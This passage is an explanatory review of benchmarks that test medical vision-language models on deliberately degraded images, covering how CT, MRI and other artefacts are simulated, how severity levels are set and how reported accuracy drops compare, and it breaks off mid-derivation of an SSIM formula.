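# Robustness benchmarks for medical vision-language models: setting degradation levels and reporting accuracy drops

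## What does an image-degradation benchmark for medical questions measure?

A medical vision-language model takes text and an image, such as a chest X-ray, a microscope slide or a photograph of a mole, and produces text or a score for each candidate answer. Some of these models were trained for medicine. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, MedGemma, an open model that Google built on its general model Gemma 3. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, are general-purpose systems that researchers test on medical images. A common test for both kinds is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image, usually by choosing among listed options.

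Most tests of medical vision-language models use clean images, but hospital images are not always clean. Patients move in the scanner, low-dose scans come out grainy, and old equipment leaves uneven brightness across the picture. An image-degradation benchmark measures how many more questions a model gets wrong when the test is repeated on deliberately degraded images. A degradation is a controlled change that lowers image quality, such as noise, blur or a simulated scanner artefact.

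### The basic experiment

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) used items that pair a photograph of a retina from APTOS, a public collection, with a question about how far diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) has advanced. The model can choose A (none), B (mild), C (moderate), D (severe), E (proliferative, the most advanced stage) or F (decline to answer). The correct answer is the image's label in APTOS.

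Suppose the model picks C for the original photograph, and C is right. The experimenter blurs the photograph, changes nothing else, and asks again. If the model now picks A, the blur is the obvious suspect. One item proves little, so the experimenter does this for hundreds or thousands of items and at several strengths of blur. Each strength is a severity level, with level 0 for the clean image, and the output is one accuracy figure per level. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, write the step as

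$I_c = C_i^s(I_0; \theta_i^s)$

where $I_0$ is the original image, $C_i^s$ is degradation type $i$ at severity level $s$, and $\theta_i^s$ holds the settings for that type and level, for instance the width of a blur. How anyone chooses those settings is a difficult matter of its own.

Everything except the image has to stay fixed, including the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave all 40 of their models the same instruction, to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Their software takes the first capital letter it finds in a longer reply and counts a reply without one as wrong, so models get no credit for declining to answer. Instead of using written replies, Hao and Floresca read the model's probabilities for the option letters directly, which gives the same result every time. Liu and colleagues sampled replies with some randomness and ran each test three times. With sampling, a few answers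 will change between the clean and degraded runs even if the blur has no effect.

An image-degradation benchmark measures how much a model's correct answers depend on image quality, for one set of questions and one way of asking them. A weak model can have a small drop simply because it had few correct answers to lose, so the drop does not measure how good the model is. Nor does a small drop show that the model reads poor images well, since blur does not affect a model that ignores the image and answers from the wording of the question.

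### Where the questions come from

Benchmark makers seldom write new questions. They mostly borrow from existing sets, and six names recur:

- VQA-RAD (2018) contains questions that clinicians asked about radiology images.
- SLAKE (2021) has questions in English and Chinese about CT, MRI and X-ray images, with outlines marking the structures in them.
- PathVQA (2020) has more than 30,000 questions about pathology images.
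- OmniMedVQA (2024) pools many older medical datasets into one large set.
- GMAI-MMBench (2024) also pools datasets, and sorts its questions by clinical task, by hospital department and by how fine a region of the image they concern.
- MedXpertQA (2025) consists of exam-style questions at specialist level.

Benchmarks that reuse questions from existing datasets also inherit their biases. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, points out that the closed questions in VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA mostly ask about findings that are present, so a model can do well by relying on the question. Reuse also makes benchmarks less independent of one another. MedQ-Deg and a later benchmark, MedFM-Robust, both draw on OmniMedVQA, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two new question sets would be.

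### Attacks and new hospitals

An adversarial attack also alters the image and leaves the question unchanged, but the attacker searches for a change that makes the model fail, usually one too faint for a person to notice. *Secure yet fragile*, a paper on medical models that several institutions train jointly, describes such changes as "visually imperceptible but semantically disruptive". A degradation is normally visible, and the software that produces it does not tailor it to the model under test. The benchmark therefore estimates how well a model handles image flaws that arise by chance. A model could lose hardly any accuracy under noise and blur and still fail under an adversarial attack.

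Moving a model to a different hospital or scanner is a different test from degrading its images. Image quality may change, but so do the patients, the diseases, the scanning routine and sometimes the labelling, and there is no clean version of each image to compare with. For example, Gurram's small model, MedScope-4B, found none of the 48 cases of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in a collection from outside the training sources. He traced the failure mainly to the training data, whose first stage had only four images with a pneumothorax. After he retrained the model with such patients in every stage, it found 53 of 100 cases in new patients. Adding noise or blur to the test images would not have exposed this fault, because it had little to do with image quality.

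### From photographs to scans

The design comes from work on ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 types of degradation, at five levels each, to the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 degraded versions of every image. The "C" stands for corruption, and several later medical benchmarks also use it in their names. Some of ImageNet-C's degradation types, especially noise and blur, also apply to medical images, but others, such as snow, frost and fog, have no counterpart in a CT scanner.

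Early medical benchmarks tested narrower tasks than question answering. Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied nine types of degradation to pathology images to test classification. ROOD-MRI (2023) uses 11 variants of degradation to test MRI segmentation, which means outlining a structure in the scan. MedMNIST-C (2024) also tests classification but covers more, with 17 types of degradation and nine imaging modalities (kinds of medical image, such as CT or ultrasound).

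Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, objected that MedMNIST-C relies on low-resolution images. Their alternative, MediMeta-C, uses high-resolution images from five datasets, one per modality: blood cells under the microscope, mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which gives cross-sections of the retina. They count seven degradation types at five levels across the five datasets, or 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 degraded test sets, but their description names eight types: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. They ruled out training on the degraded images, since a given kind of noise is no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on it. They call the degraded images a "distribution shift", a term that other researchers also use for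 a change of hospital.

MediMeta-C tests vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as the name of a disease, and choosing the closest match. Each dataset has one task, and the model is not given a real question. Allowing any question about an image makes the measurement richer but harder to interpret. The same CT slice can be paired with a question about which organ it shows or one about a lesion a few millimetres wide. A blur that leaves the organ recognizable may hide the lesion, so the size of the accuracy drop depends partly on the mix of questions.

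### The benchmarks that ask questions

Five benchmarks from November 2025 onwards ask models questions about degraded images. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) asks about disease in every image and uses equal numbers of normal and diseased cases. *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustMed-Bench, which also adds typing errors and irrelevant sentences to the questions. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has by far the most types of degradation, and tests captioning and locating structures as well as question answering. The other two are MedQ-Deg and the study by Hao and Floresca.

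| Benchmark | Questions | Modalities | Degradation types (image) | Levels besides clean | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, November 2025 | 600 images with a disease question; 6,600 items counting degraded copies | 3 (brain MRI, OCT, chest X-ray) | 5 | 2 (weak, strong) | 5, one of them in two versions |
| RobustMed-Bench, Xu and colleagues, December 2025 | 1,500 from SLAKE, plus a second set | 3 (CT, MRI, X-ray) | 6 | several | 5 |
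| MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | 24,894 items | 7 | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| MedFM-Robust, Cui and colleagues, May 2026 | 500 samples | 8 | 40 (12 general, 28 medical) | 5 | 5 |
| Hao and Floresca, October 2026 | 14,136 screened; at most 64 per answer class degraded | 3 (radiology, retinal photographs, skin images) | 2 (noise, blur) | 14, the last a black image | 3 tried, 1 usable |

The headline numbers need careful reading. MedQ-Deg lists three severity degrees, but the first is the clean image. Its breakdown by degradation type adds up to 20,588 items, about 4,300 fewer than the stated total of 24,894. The missing items could be the clean originals, which have no degradation type, but the paper does not state this. A benchmark with many degradation types also may not apply every type to every question. MedFM-Robust applies only the degradations that suit each image's modality. In RobustMed-Bench,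 the CT images have two types, the MRI images three and the X-rays one.

The five studies do not all measure the same thing. Liu et al. and Cui et al. follow the basic experiment closely, asking the same questions at each level and comparing accuracies. Xu et al. do too, except that 64% of their SLAKE questions are open-ended, and they score those by word overlap between the model's reply and the reference answer. Cheng et al. compare accuracies only at the weak level. They made the strong level so severe that nobody could classify the image reliably, and at that level they count how often the model's reply describes the quality as poor.

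Hao and Floresca's method differs most from the others. They first discard every item that the model fails to answer correctly and confidently on the clean image, then degrade the remaining images step by step towards black. Their figures therefore describe only answers that were correct and confident at the start, and they warn against reading them as overall failure rates. Of their three models, only MedGemma had enough such answers to follow, so they can show the shape of the decline in detail for just one model. MedQ-Deg is the strongest of the five for comparing many models, though with two degraded levels it can show little of that shape.

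### How old the tested models are

Most of the models in these benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025. The newest commercial models in MedQ-Deg are from the generation of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. MedFM-Robust, which appeared in May 2026, uses GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as its general-purpose models. The scores therefore do not describe the strongest models of late 2026. It is unknown whether newer models lose less accuracy on poor images, since higher accuracy on clean images does not guarantee a smaller drop.

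Research since the summer of 2026 has done little to close the gap. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) covers 16 models, but they are open models such as Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, and they judge image quality. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) includes the more recent GPT-5.4, in an experiment that rearranges the slices of a brain MRI scan without changing their quality. GPT-5.4 changed its diagnosis for 3.3% to 14.4% of patients, depending on the type of scan and the rearrangement. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mainly replaces the whole image with one from another study, to test whether the answer depends on the image when the model also has the written radiology report.

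As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the generation of models that includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 on graded degradation of medical images. Gurram's study, from November 2026, comes closest. He tested nine commercial models, including those three, and his material includes 170 degraded views with heavy blur, noise, compression or an image of the wrong kind. Each degradation has only one strength. Unlike the benchmarks in the table, the scoring on degraded views rewards asking for a better image (0.5 points) more than answering correctly (0.25 points), and a wrong claim loses 2 points. A model that answered correctly on every degraded view would therefore score lower on those views than one that always asked for a better image.

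## Which degradations are simulated, and how?

General degradations, such as noise, blur, changes in brightness or contrast, JPEG compression and rotation, can be applied to a chest X-ray, a skin photograph or any other picture with the same few lines of code. Scanner-specific degradations imitate flaws with a physical cause in one kind of equipment, such as the streaks that appear when a CT scanner measures from too few directions. Simulating these properly requires converting the finished picture back into scanner measurements, degrading those, and rebuilding the picture.

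In MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues use 18 types of degradation. Nine are general and nine are modality-specific, but the general types account for two thirds of the items.

### General degradations

Most general degradations are arithmetic on pixel values. For Gaussian noise, the program draws a random number for each pixel from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it:

$I_c(x) = I_0(x) + n(x), \quad n(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$

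Here $I_0(x)$ is the original grey value at position $x$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\sigma = 10$ on a scale from 0 to 255, about two thirds of the pixels change by less than 10 grey levels. Liu and colleagues compare this to thermal noise in the detector's electronics, but the comparison is only approximate for MRI. MRI images show magnitudes, which cannot be negative, so real noise in their dark areas follows a skewed (Rician) distribution.

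Cui and colleagues add two other kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, so it is strongest in bright areas. It resembles the natural grain of ultrasound.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In Gaussian blur the weights fall off equally in all directions, as with a lens out of focus, while motion blur averages along a line. Lowering the resolution means shrinking the image and enlarging it again. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block coarsely, which removes faint texture and, at high compression, leaves visible block edges.

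Changing the brightness means adding the same number to every pixel. Reducing the contrast pulls every pixel towards the average grey value $m$:

$I_c(x) = m + c\,(I_0(x) - m), \quad 0 < c < 1$

A third intensity change, which MedQ-Deg lists as "exposure", raises each grey value (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a power. This shifts the mid-tones but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. All three changes preserve the order of the grey values, so a lesion lighter than its surroundings stays lighter unless both become pure black or pure white.

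Unlike most of the other degradations, rotation, shifting and cropping hardly lower image quality, because they move pixels around and lose little except corners or margins. They test whether the model depends on the usual orientation and framing. Despite its name, the "motion interference" category of MedQ-Deg consists of 2,718 rotated items and 274 shifted ones. The benchmark counts motion blur, the smear that a moving patient leaves, under blur.

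### Low-dose CT

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much gets through, and a computer reconstructs a cross-sectional image from these measurements. A lower dose means fewer X-ray photons, which makes the measurements less precise.

Suppose the tube sends $N_0$ photons along one ray. The tissue absorbs some of them. On average $N_0 e^{-p}$ arrive, where $p$, the projection value, is the total attenuation along the ray. The actual count $N$ varies at random around this average and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events:

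$N \sim \text{Poisson}(N_0 e^{-p})$

The scanner then works back to the projection value with a logarithm:

$\hat{p} = \ln(N_0 / N)$

A Poisson count with average $\bar{N}$ typically strays from it by $\sqrt{\bar{N}}$, which is a relative error of $1/\sqrt{\bar{N}}$. Unless the counts are very low, the logarithm turns this relative error into an error of the same size in $\hat{p}$:

$\sigma_p \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0 e^{-p}}}$

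The dose is proportional to $N_0$. Dividing the dose by four halves the square root of $N_0$, which doubles the noise in the projections. If 10,000 photons arrive on average, the count varies by about 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose, 2,500 arrive and the count varies by about 50, or 2%.

The formula also shows that the noise grows with $p$. Rays that cross a lot of bone, such as those through both shoulders, are the noisiest and leave streaks in the reconstructed image. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels does not produce these streaks.

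To simulate all this on a finished slice, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes the projections of the slice from every angle. Together they form a table called a sinogram.
2. It converts each projection value into an expected photon count for the chosen $N_0$.
3. It replaces each expected count with a random draw from the Poisson distribution.
4. It takes the logarithm and reconstructs the slice, usually by filtered back-projection, which sharpens each projection and smears it back across the picture.

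Liu and colleagues apply Poisson noise to the sinogram. Their tools include Torch Radon, a library of fast CT routines. They do not report the photon counts they chose.

### CT with missing angles

Two further CT degradations use the same sinogram but leave out part of it. Sparse-view CT keeps, for example, only every fourth or every tenth angle, which in a real scanner would reduce radiation dose and scan time. Reconstruction needs many overlapping projections to cancel each other's smears, so using too few leaves thin streaks around dense objects. Xu and colleagues describe these artefacts as regular stripes, which is more physically accurate than Liu and colleagues' description of them as rings, since rings normally come from a faulty detector element.

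Limited-angle CT drops a block of neighbouring angles to simulate a scanner that can travel only part of the way around the patient. CT captures an edge well only if some rays run along it, so edges parallel to the missing rays smear or vanish while other edges stay sharp. The image a model receives could show one wall of an organ clearly but not another.

Cui and colleagues chose different CT faults. A metal implant blocks nearly all the photons, leaving the scanner almost no signal to take the logarithm of, and streaks spread from the metal. In beam hardening, the body absorbs the lower-energy photons first, and the remaining beam passes through more easily. This makes the middle of the slice look less dense than it is, an effect called cupping.

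### MRI

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, meaning how strongly the image varies at each scale and in each direction. Radiologists call the table of these measurements k-space. Its centre holds the broad shapes and its outer parts hold edges and fine detail. An inverse Fourier transform converts k-space into an image.

Scanners collect k-space line by line, which takes time, so skipping lines speeds up the scan. The simulation transforms the picture into k-space, sets some lines to zero and transforms it back:

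$I_c = \left| \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big( M \cdot \mathcal{F}(I_0) \big) \right|$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M$ is 1 for the lines to keep and 0 for the rest. If the mask removes every second line, points half a picture apart become indistinguishable, and a second copy of the anatomy overlaps the first, shifted by half the picture. This overlap is called aliasing. In RobustMed-Bench, aliasing comes instead from a field of view smaller than the body part, but the result is similar because the parts outside the field fold back onto the picture.

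Ghosting comes from regular movement. If the patient breathes while the scanner is collecting lines of k-space, the lines from the in-breath differ from those from the out-breath, and this regular difference puts faint, evenly spaced copies of the moving parts across the image. A program can produce the effect by changing every third or fourth line. Liu and colleagues define their version as motion-induced Gibbs ringing, which conflates two different artifacts. Gibbs ringing is a ripple beside sharp edges that appears when the scan leaves out the outer part of k-space, even if the patient lies still.

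A bias field is a slow change in brightness across the picture, because the scanner's coils do not excite and receive signal equally well everywhere. The simulation multiplies the picture by a smooth function $b$:

$I_c(x,y) = I_0(x,y)\, b(x,y), \quad b(x,y) = \exp\Big( \sum_{i+j \le 3} a_{ij}\, x^i y^j \Big)$

In this common form, the exponential keeps $b$ positive, the low powers of $x$ and $y$ keep it smooth, and the size of the random coefficients $a_{ij}$ sets the strength. One side of a brain might end up at 70% of its original brightness and the other at 130%.

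TorchIO, a Python library for preparing and altering medical images, includes several of these effects. Cheng and colleagues used it for noise, motion and bias fields, and added rotation and cropping. They applied all five types to brain MRI, OCT and chest X-rays, although on a chest X-ray a bias field can at best represent uneven exposure.

### Slides, ultrasound and endoscopy

For the remaining modalities, most simulations alter the finished image. Pathology laboratories stain tissue with dyes, and the colour varies with the batch and the timing. Cui and colleagues imitate this by shifting hue, saturation and brightness. Liu and colleagues instead paste objects onto the slide image: round red blood cells, semi-transparent circles for air bubbles under the cover glass, and irregular dark spots for folded tissue or clumps of dye. These overlays probably come from Froodo, a framework for testing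 how models handle unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues list it among their tools but do not say which tool produced which type of degradation. Unlike noise, a pasted bubble affects only the area it covers, so the same setting can hide the one important cell in one image and only empty glass in another.

An ultrasound probe sends out sound and records the echoes. Bone or a gallstone reflects nearly all of the sound, so the area behind it appears as a dark acoustic shadow. A program can add a shadow by choosing a point and darkening the band beyond it. Reverberation occurs when sound bounces back and forth between two strong reflectors. Each extra round trip delays the echo, so the machine draws more copies of the reflector at equal distances, each fainter than the last.

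An endoscope's lamp sits beside the camera, and wet tissue reflects its light straight back as white glare. The simulation imitates this glare by adding bright spots to the image. Pixels that reach full white lose all information about the colour of the tissue underneath.

| Images | MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues | MedFM-Robust, Cui and colleagues | RobustMed-Bench, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
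| CT | low dose, sparse view, limited angle | metal streaks, cupping | low dose, sparse view |
| MRI | undersampling, ghosting, bias field | ghosting, bias field | patient motion, aliasing, banding |
| X-ray | general types only | scatter, exposure, grid patterns | patient movement |
| Pathology | blood cells, dark spots, bubbles | stain shifts | not included |
| Ultrasound | general types only | shadowing, reverberation | not included |
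| Endoscopy | general types only | glare, bubbles | not included |
| OCT | not included | shadow, blink, defocus | not included |

The MedFM-Robust column has 15 entries, although the benchmark has 28 modality-specific types. The paper's method description names only these 15 and gives no formulas, so readers have to look in the published code for the rest. Xu and colleagues explain the clinical cause of each of their six types but not how they simulated the degradation. For example, they attribute banding, a pattern of regular stripes, to radio interference.

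### Starting from finished pictures

The CT and MRI methods above assume raw measurements, or at least an image with the full range of values. But public question sets mostly contain JPEG or PNG files with 256 grey levels, which matters a good deal for CT.

CT values run from −1000 for air through 0 for water to well above 1000 for dense bone. To show soft tissue clearly, radiologists pick a window, for instance from −160 to 240, and spread the grey levels over that range only. Values below the window turn black and values above it turn white, so lung, at about −800, looks the same as the air outside the body.

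Projecting such a picture back gives the wrong amount of noise, as a rough calculation shows. Water attenuates X-rays by about 0.2 per centimetre and lung by about a fifth of that, so 20 cm of lung gives $p = 0.8$. If the program takes black to mean −160 HU, the bottom of the window, it assigns the lung 84% of the attenuation of water and gets $p = 3.4$. The simulated ray then has one-thirteenth as many photons as the real one, and its noise is 3.6 times too strong. Rays through dense bone get too little noise because the window caps the bone's value. The error would be different if the program took black to mean empty space.

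MRI researchers have studied a related problem more closely, which arises when they simulate undersampled scans from processed images. *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) notes that most public databases hold such images. Commercial scanners often pad k-space with zeros, combine the signals of several coils and discard part of the information, and storage may add JPEG compression. If researchers compute k-space from a processed image and remove lines, reconstruction algorithms look better than they are. The error scores do not reveal this because the reference image has gone through the same processing. A review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), adds that raw k-space is scarce because scans are long and expensive, and that mixing raw and processed data makes published results hard to compare. Even data labeled "fully sampled" may not be raw. *Theoretical Bounds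 on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (2025) shows an example from a popular public dataset in which an algorithm had filled in some of the k-space points.

These three papers' point that k-space computed from a processed image differs from what a scanner measures also applies to question answering, and artefacts made from that k-space will differ too. Their finding of inflated scores does not carry over directly, because they study image reconstruction algorithms, whereas a question-answering model receives the already degraded image.

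None of the four benchmark papers reports starting from raw scanner data. Liu and colleagues describe sub-sampling "raw sinogram measurements", but their images come from OmniMedVQA, GMAI-MMBench and MedXpertQA. These datasets supply pictures, so Liu and colleagues must have computed the sinograms from the pictures. Xu and colleagues start from SLAKE and OmniMedVQA, and Cheng and colleagues from public image collections. Cui and colleagues use OmniMedVQA for their questions and do not mention reconstructing raw data.

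This is a modest flaw when measuring the accuracy drop, since a CT slice is grainy whatever the source of the grain. It is a bigger problem for the label, because "low dose" in these benchmarks cannot be converted into an actual dose. The results therefore don't show what accuracy to expect at a quarter of the usual radiation. Simulated glare, bubbles and stain shifts mostly avoid this problem because the original data are photographs.

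### Which types do most damage

Liu and colleagues ran the largest comparison. The table shows the mean over their 40 models and both degraded levels. The last column is the degraded accuracy plus the drop.

| Category in MedQ-Deg | Items | Accuracy on degraded images (%) | Drop (points) | Implied clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 5,322 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 59.6 |
| Motion (mostly rotation) | 2,992 | 59.8 | 4.6 | 64.4 |
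| Noise | 3,796 | 57.1 | 3.2 | 60.3 |
| Resolution and blur | 6,632 | 59.2 | 3.0 | 62.2 |
| Intensity | 1,846 | 63.5 | 2.0 | 65.5 |

They attribute the accuracy drop in the table's top row to models learning mostly from ordinary photographs, which contain no scanner artefacts. The breakdown by model type offers little support for this. Models with medical training lost 5.5 points to artefacts, about the same as the commercial models (5.4) and the open general ones (5.3). The explanation could still hold if the medical training images were nearly all clean. But it does not fit the drop from rotation in the second row, because rotated photographs are fairly common. Cheng and colleagues also found that rotation lowered accuracy in all their applications, and they suspect that models see most medical images in a single orientation during training.

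The "artefacts" category also groups dissimilar degradations. Sparse-view and limited-angle CT make up 54% of it, the three MRI types 37% and the pathology overlays 9%. Low-dose CT noise falls under noise, although it is as scanner-specific as any of these.

Xu and colleagues report results for each of their six degradation types separately. The table shows the accuracy of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the closed questions from SLAKE and on the multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA.

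| Degradation | SLAKE: clean accuracy (%) | SLAKE: drop (points) | OmniMedVQA: clean accuracy (%) | OmniMedVQA: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI aliasing | 77.05 | 22.95 | 73.62 | 24.85 |
| MRI patient motion | 77.05 | 6.56 | 73.62 | 4.91 |
| MRI banding | 77.05 | 1.64 | 73.62 | 4.29 |
| CT sparse view | 73.48 | 13.63 | 54.68 | 6.90 |
| CT low dose | 73.48 | 7.57 | 54.68 | 11.58 |
| X-ray patient movement | 88.89 | 8.33 | 78.35 | 6.11 |

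Aliasing reduces accuracy far more than any other degradation on both question sets. It was also the worst type for the other four models, which lost between 16 and 35 points on the closed SLAKE questions. Xu and colleagues reason that overlapping copies destroy the image's overall structure, whereas the other types affect only detail. Results from their repair method, which shifts the model's internal representation of a degraded image towards that of a clean one, fit this explanation. With the repair, Qwen's loss was only 0.05 points under banding but still 16.79 under aliasing, presumably because much of the information was gone.

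The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Qwen's MRI percentages on SLAKE are all multiples of 1/61, so the banding drop of 1.64 points is one question out of 61. The two CT degradations also rank differently on the two question sets, with sparse view worse on SLAKE and low dose worse on OmniMedVQA. The drops also depend on the form of the question. On closed SLAKE questions, Lingshu-7B, a medical model, lost 1.43 points under sparse view and 2.86 under low dose, compared with 15.32 and 4.54 on open questions, which are scored by word overlap.

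In MedFM-Robust, Cui and colleagues report that motion blur and Gaussian blur were the most damaging degradations, each lowering accuracy by about 8 points in question answering without extra training, while scanner-specific types had a moderate effect. It is unclear which models the 8-point figure covers. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone lost 36.1 points, while MedGemma lost 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini lost about 6. If these are averages over all degradation types, the mean loss across the five models is at least 9 points, which is more than the loss reported for the worst type.

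Cheng and colleagues found that random noise did the most harm, especially on chest X-rays. There, the accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a model that scores candidate answers, fell from 0.760 to 0.466, which is no better than guessing because half the images were normal and half diseased. Some degradations raised accuracy. Cropping brain MRI images improved the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3% of its clean accuracy, probably because it removed empty background around the head. A bias field improved GPT-4o by 8.9%, probably because the model refused fewer questions and the scoring counts a refusal as wrong.

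*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* provides a fifth ranking, based on how much each degradation lowers the quality ratings that models give to images. Pixelation lowered ratings by 20.6% on average, and brightness changes lowered them by only 0.8%. Some models rated degraded mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones, so a lower rating is at best a rough sign that a model has detected the damage.

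### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies use the same name for different operations. "Motion" is mostly rotation in MedQ-Deg, a directional smear in MedFM-Robust, ghosting in the MRI scans of RobustMed-Bench and a TorchIO effect in the study by Cheng and colleagues, so the four sets of "motion" results are not directly comparable. The strength of the degradations also differs, and nobody has shown that a "severe" blur and a "severe" ghost are equally severe.

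The images and questions also differ between degradation types, even within one benchmark. Low-dose noise appears only in CT questions, while Gaussian noise also appears in questions about skin, bowel and bone. MedQ-Deg applied three degradations to each question, chosen at random from those that suited its modality. If every category had used the same questions, the clean accuracies in the last column of the MedQ-Deg table would be equal, but they range from 59.6% to 65.5%. The difference between the 5.4-point drop for artefacts and the 3.0-point drop for blur therefore reflects both the degradations and the questions, and the published averages do not separate the two effects.

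Which degradations do the most damage depends on the task as much as on the questions. When Cui and colleagues tested models that had extra training in locating a structure with a box, compression artefacts and Gaussian noise were the most damaging types, lowering scores by 32.9 and 32.6 points. Written captions hardly changed under any type. In segmentation, nine of the 15 most damaging types were modality-specific.

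The most consistent finding is that intensity changes have smaller effects than other degradations. They have the smallest effect in MedQ-Deg, and brightness barely affects the quality ratings. Aliasing is a good candidate for the largest effect, but only RobustMed-Bench reports it as a separate type.

A fair comparison of general and modality-specific degradations would apply both to the same images at matched strength. None of the four papers reports such a comparison for question answering. Cui and colleagues come close for segmentation, reporting for each dataset how much each type reduces the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines (1 is a perfect match). For MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, after full retraining on each dataset, modality-specific degradations reduced overlap more on skin images (0.034 against 0.020) and the optic disc (0.023 against 0.011), while general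 ones reduced it more on brain MRI (0.022 against 0.011) and endoscopy (0.046 against 0.031).

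## How are severity levels set, and are they comparable?

A severity level, like "mild" or "level 3", is a name for one value of a degradation's strength setting, such as the standard deviation of the noise or the number of CT angles kept. Benchmark makers have so far used five methods to choose the value for each level.

### Preset parameters

The simplest method is to pick values by eye and apply them to every image. ImageNet-C does this, with five fixed settings for each degradation type. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) does the same for vision-language models and everyday images, and lists all its values. Its low, mid and high levels of Gaussian noise have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The corresponding levels are quality 80, 50 and 20 for JPEG compression, and 5, 15 and 30 degrees for rotation.

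Anyone can exactly reproduce levels set as fixed parameter values, which is an advantage. But the labels only order the values within each type of degradation, from visibly weaker to visibly stronger. A rotation of 30 degrees and a JPEG quality of 20 are both labeled "high", but that doesn't mean they are equally severe.

Cheng and colleagues define their weak level as one at which the image is partly obscured but still interpretable, and their strong level as one at which nobody could classify the image reliably. However, the settings for both levels are presets. The researchers list this as a limitation and call for a quantified threshold in future work, for instance one based on the measured difference between the degraded image and the original.

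The definitions also fit some degradation types badly. Strong noise can hide a tumour, but strong rotation only changes the image's orientation, which a doctor can correct. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged poor quality in 94.5% of brain MRI images with strong noise and showed no ability to flag strong rotation. Cheng and colleagues count both kinds of image as ungradable, so failing to flag the rotated ones lowers the model's score, even though that was the right response if the images were readable.

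### A similarity target

Cui and colleagues define severity levels by how similar the degraded image is to the original, rather than by the settings used to degrade it. They measure similarity with SSIM, the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. Their five levels are SSIM ranges of 0.90–0.98, 0.80–0.89, 0.70–0.79, 0.60–0.69 and 0.50–0.59.

SSIM compares the two images in small windows, each a few pixels wide:

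$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

Here $x$ is the original window and $y$ the degraded one. The means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are their average brightness, and the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ measure how much the grey values vary within each. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is large when light and dark fall in the same places in both. The first fraction therefore compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas, and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when grey values run from 0 to 1. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. The MedFM-Robust paper gives neither the window size nor the constants, so the calculations here use the usual values for both.

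For added noise the formula becomes much simpler. Noise centred on zero hardly changes the average brightness, so the first fraction is close to 1. The noise is independent of the picture, so the covariance stays at $\sigma_x^2$, while the variance of the degraded window rises to $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2$, where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This gives

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma_x^2 + C_2}{2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2 + C_2}$$

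Cui and colleagues find the setting for a band by binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each step. For a textured patch with $\sigma_x^2 = 0.01$, a target of level 3 (SSIM 0.70–0.79) and a noise range of 0 to 0.4, the search starts at 0.2. This gives an SSIM of 0.34, which is too low. Halving the noise to 0.1 gives 0.68, still slightly too low. Noise of 0.05 gives 0.89, which is too high, and 0.075 gives 0.79, so the search stops.

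The trouble is that the answer depends on the patch. Solving the formula for the noise gives

$$\sigma_n \approx \sqrt{(2\sigma_x^2 + C_2)\left(\frac{1}{\text{SSIM}} - 1\right)}$$

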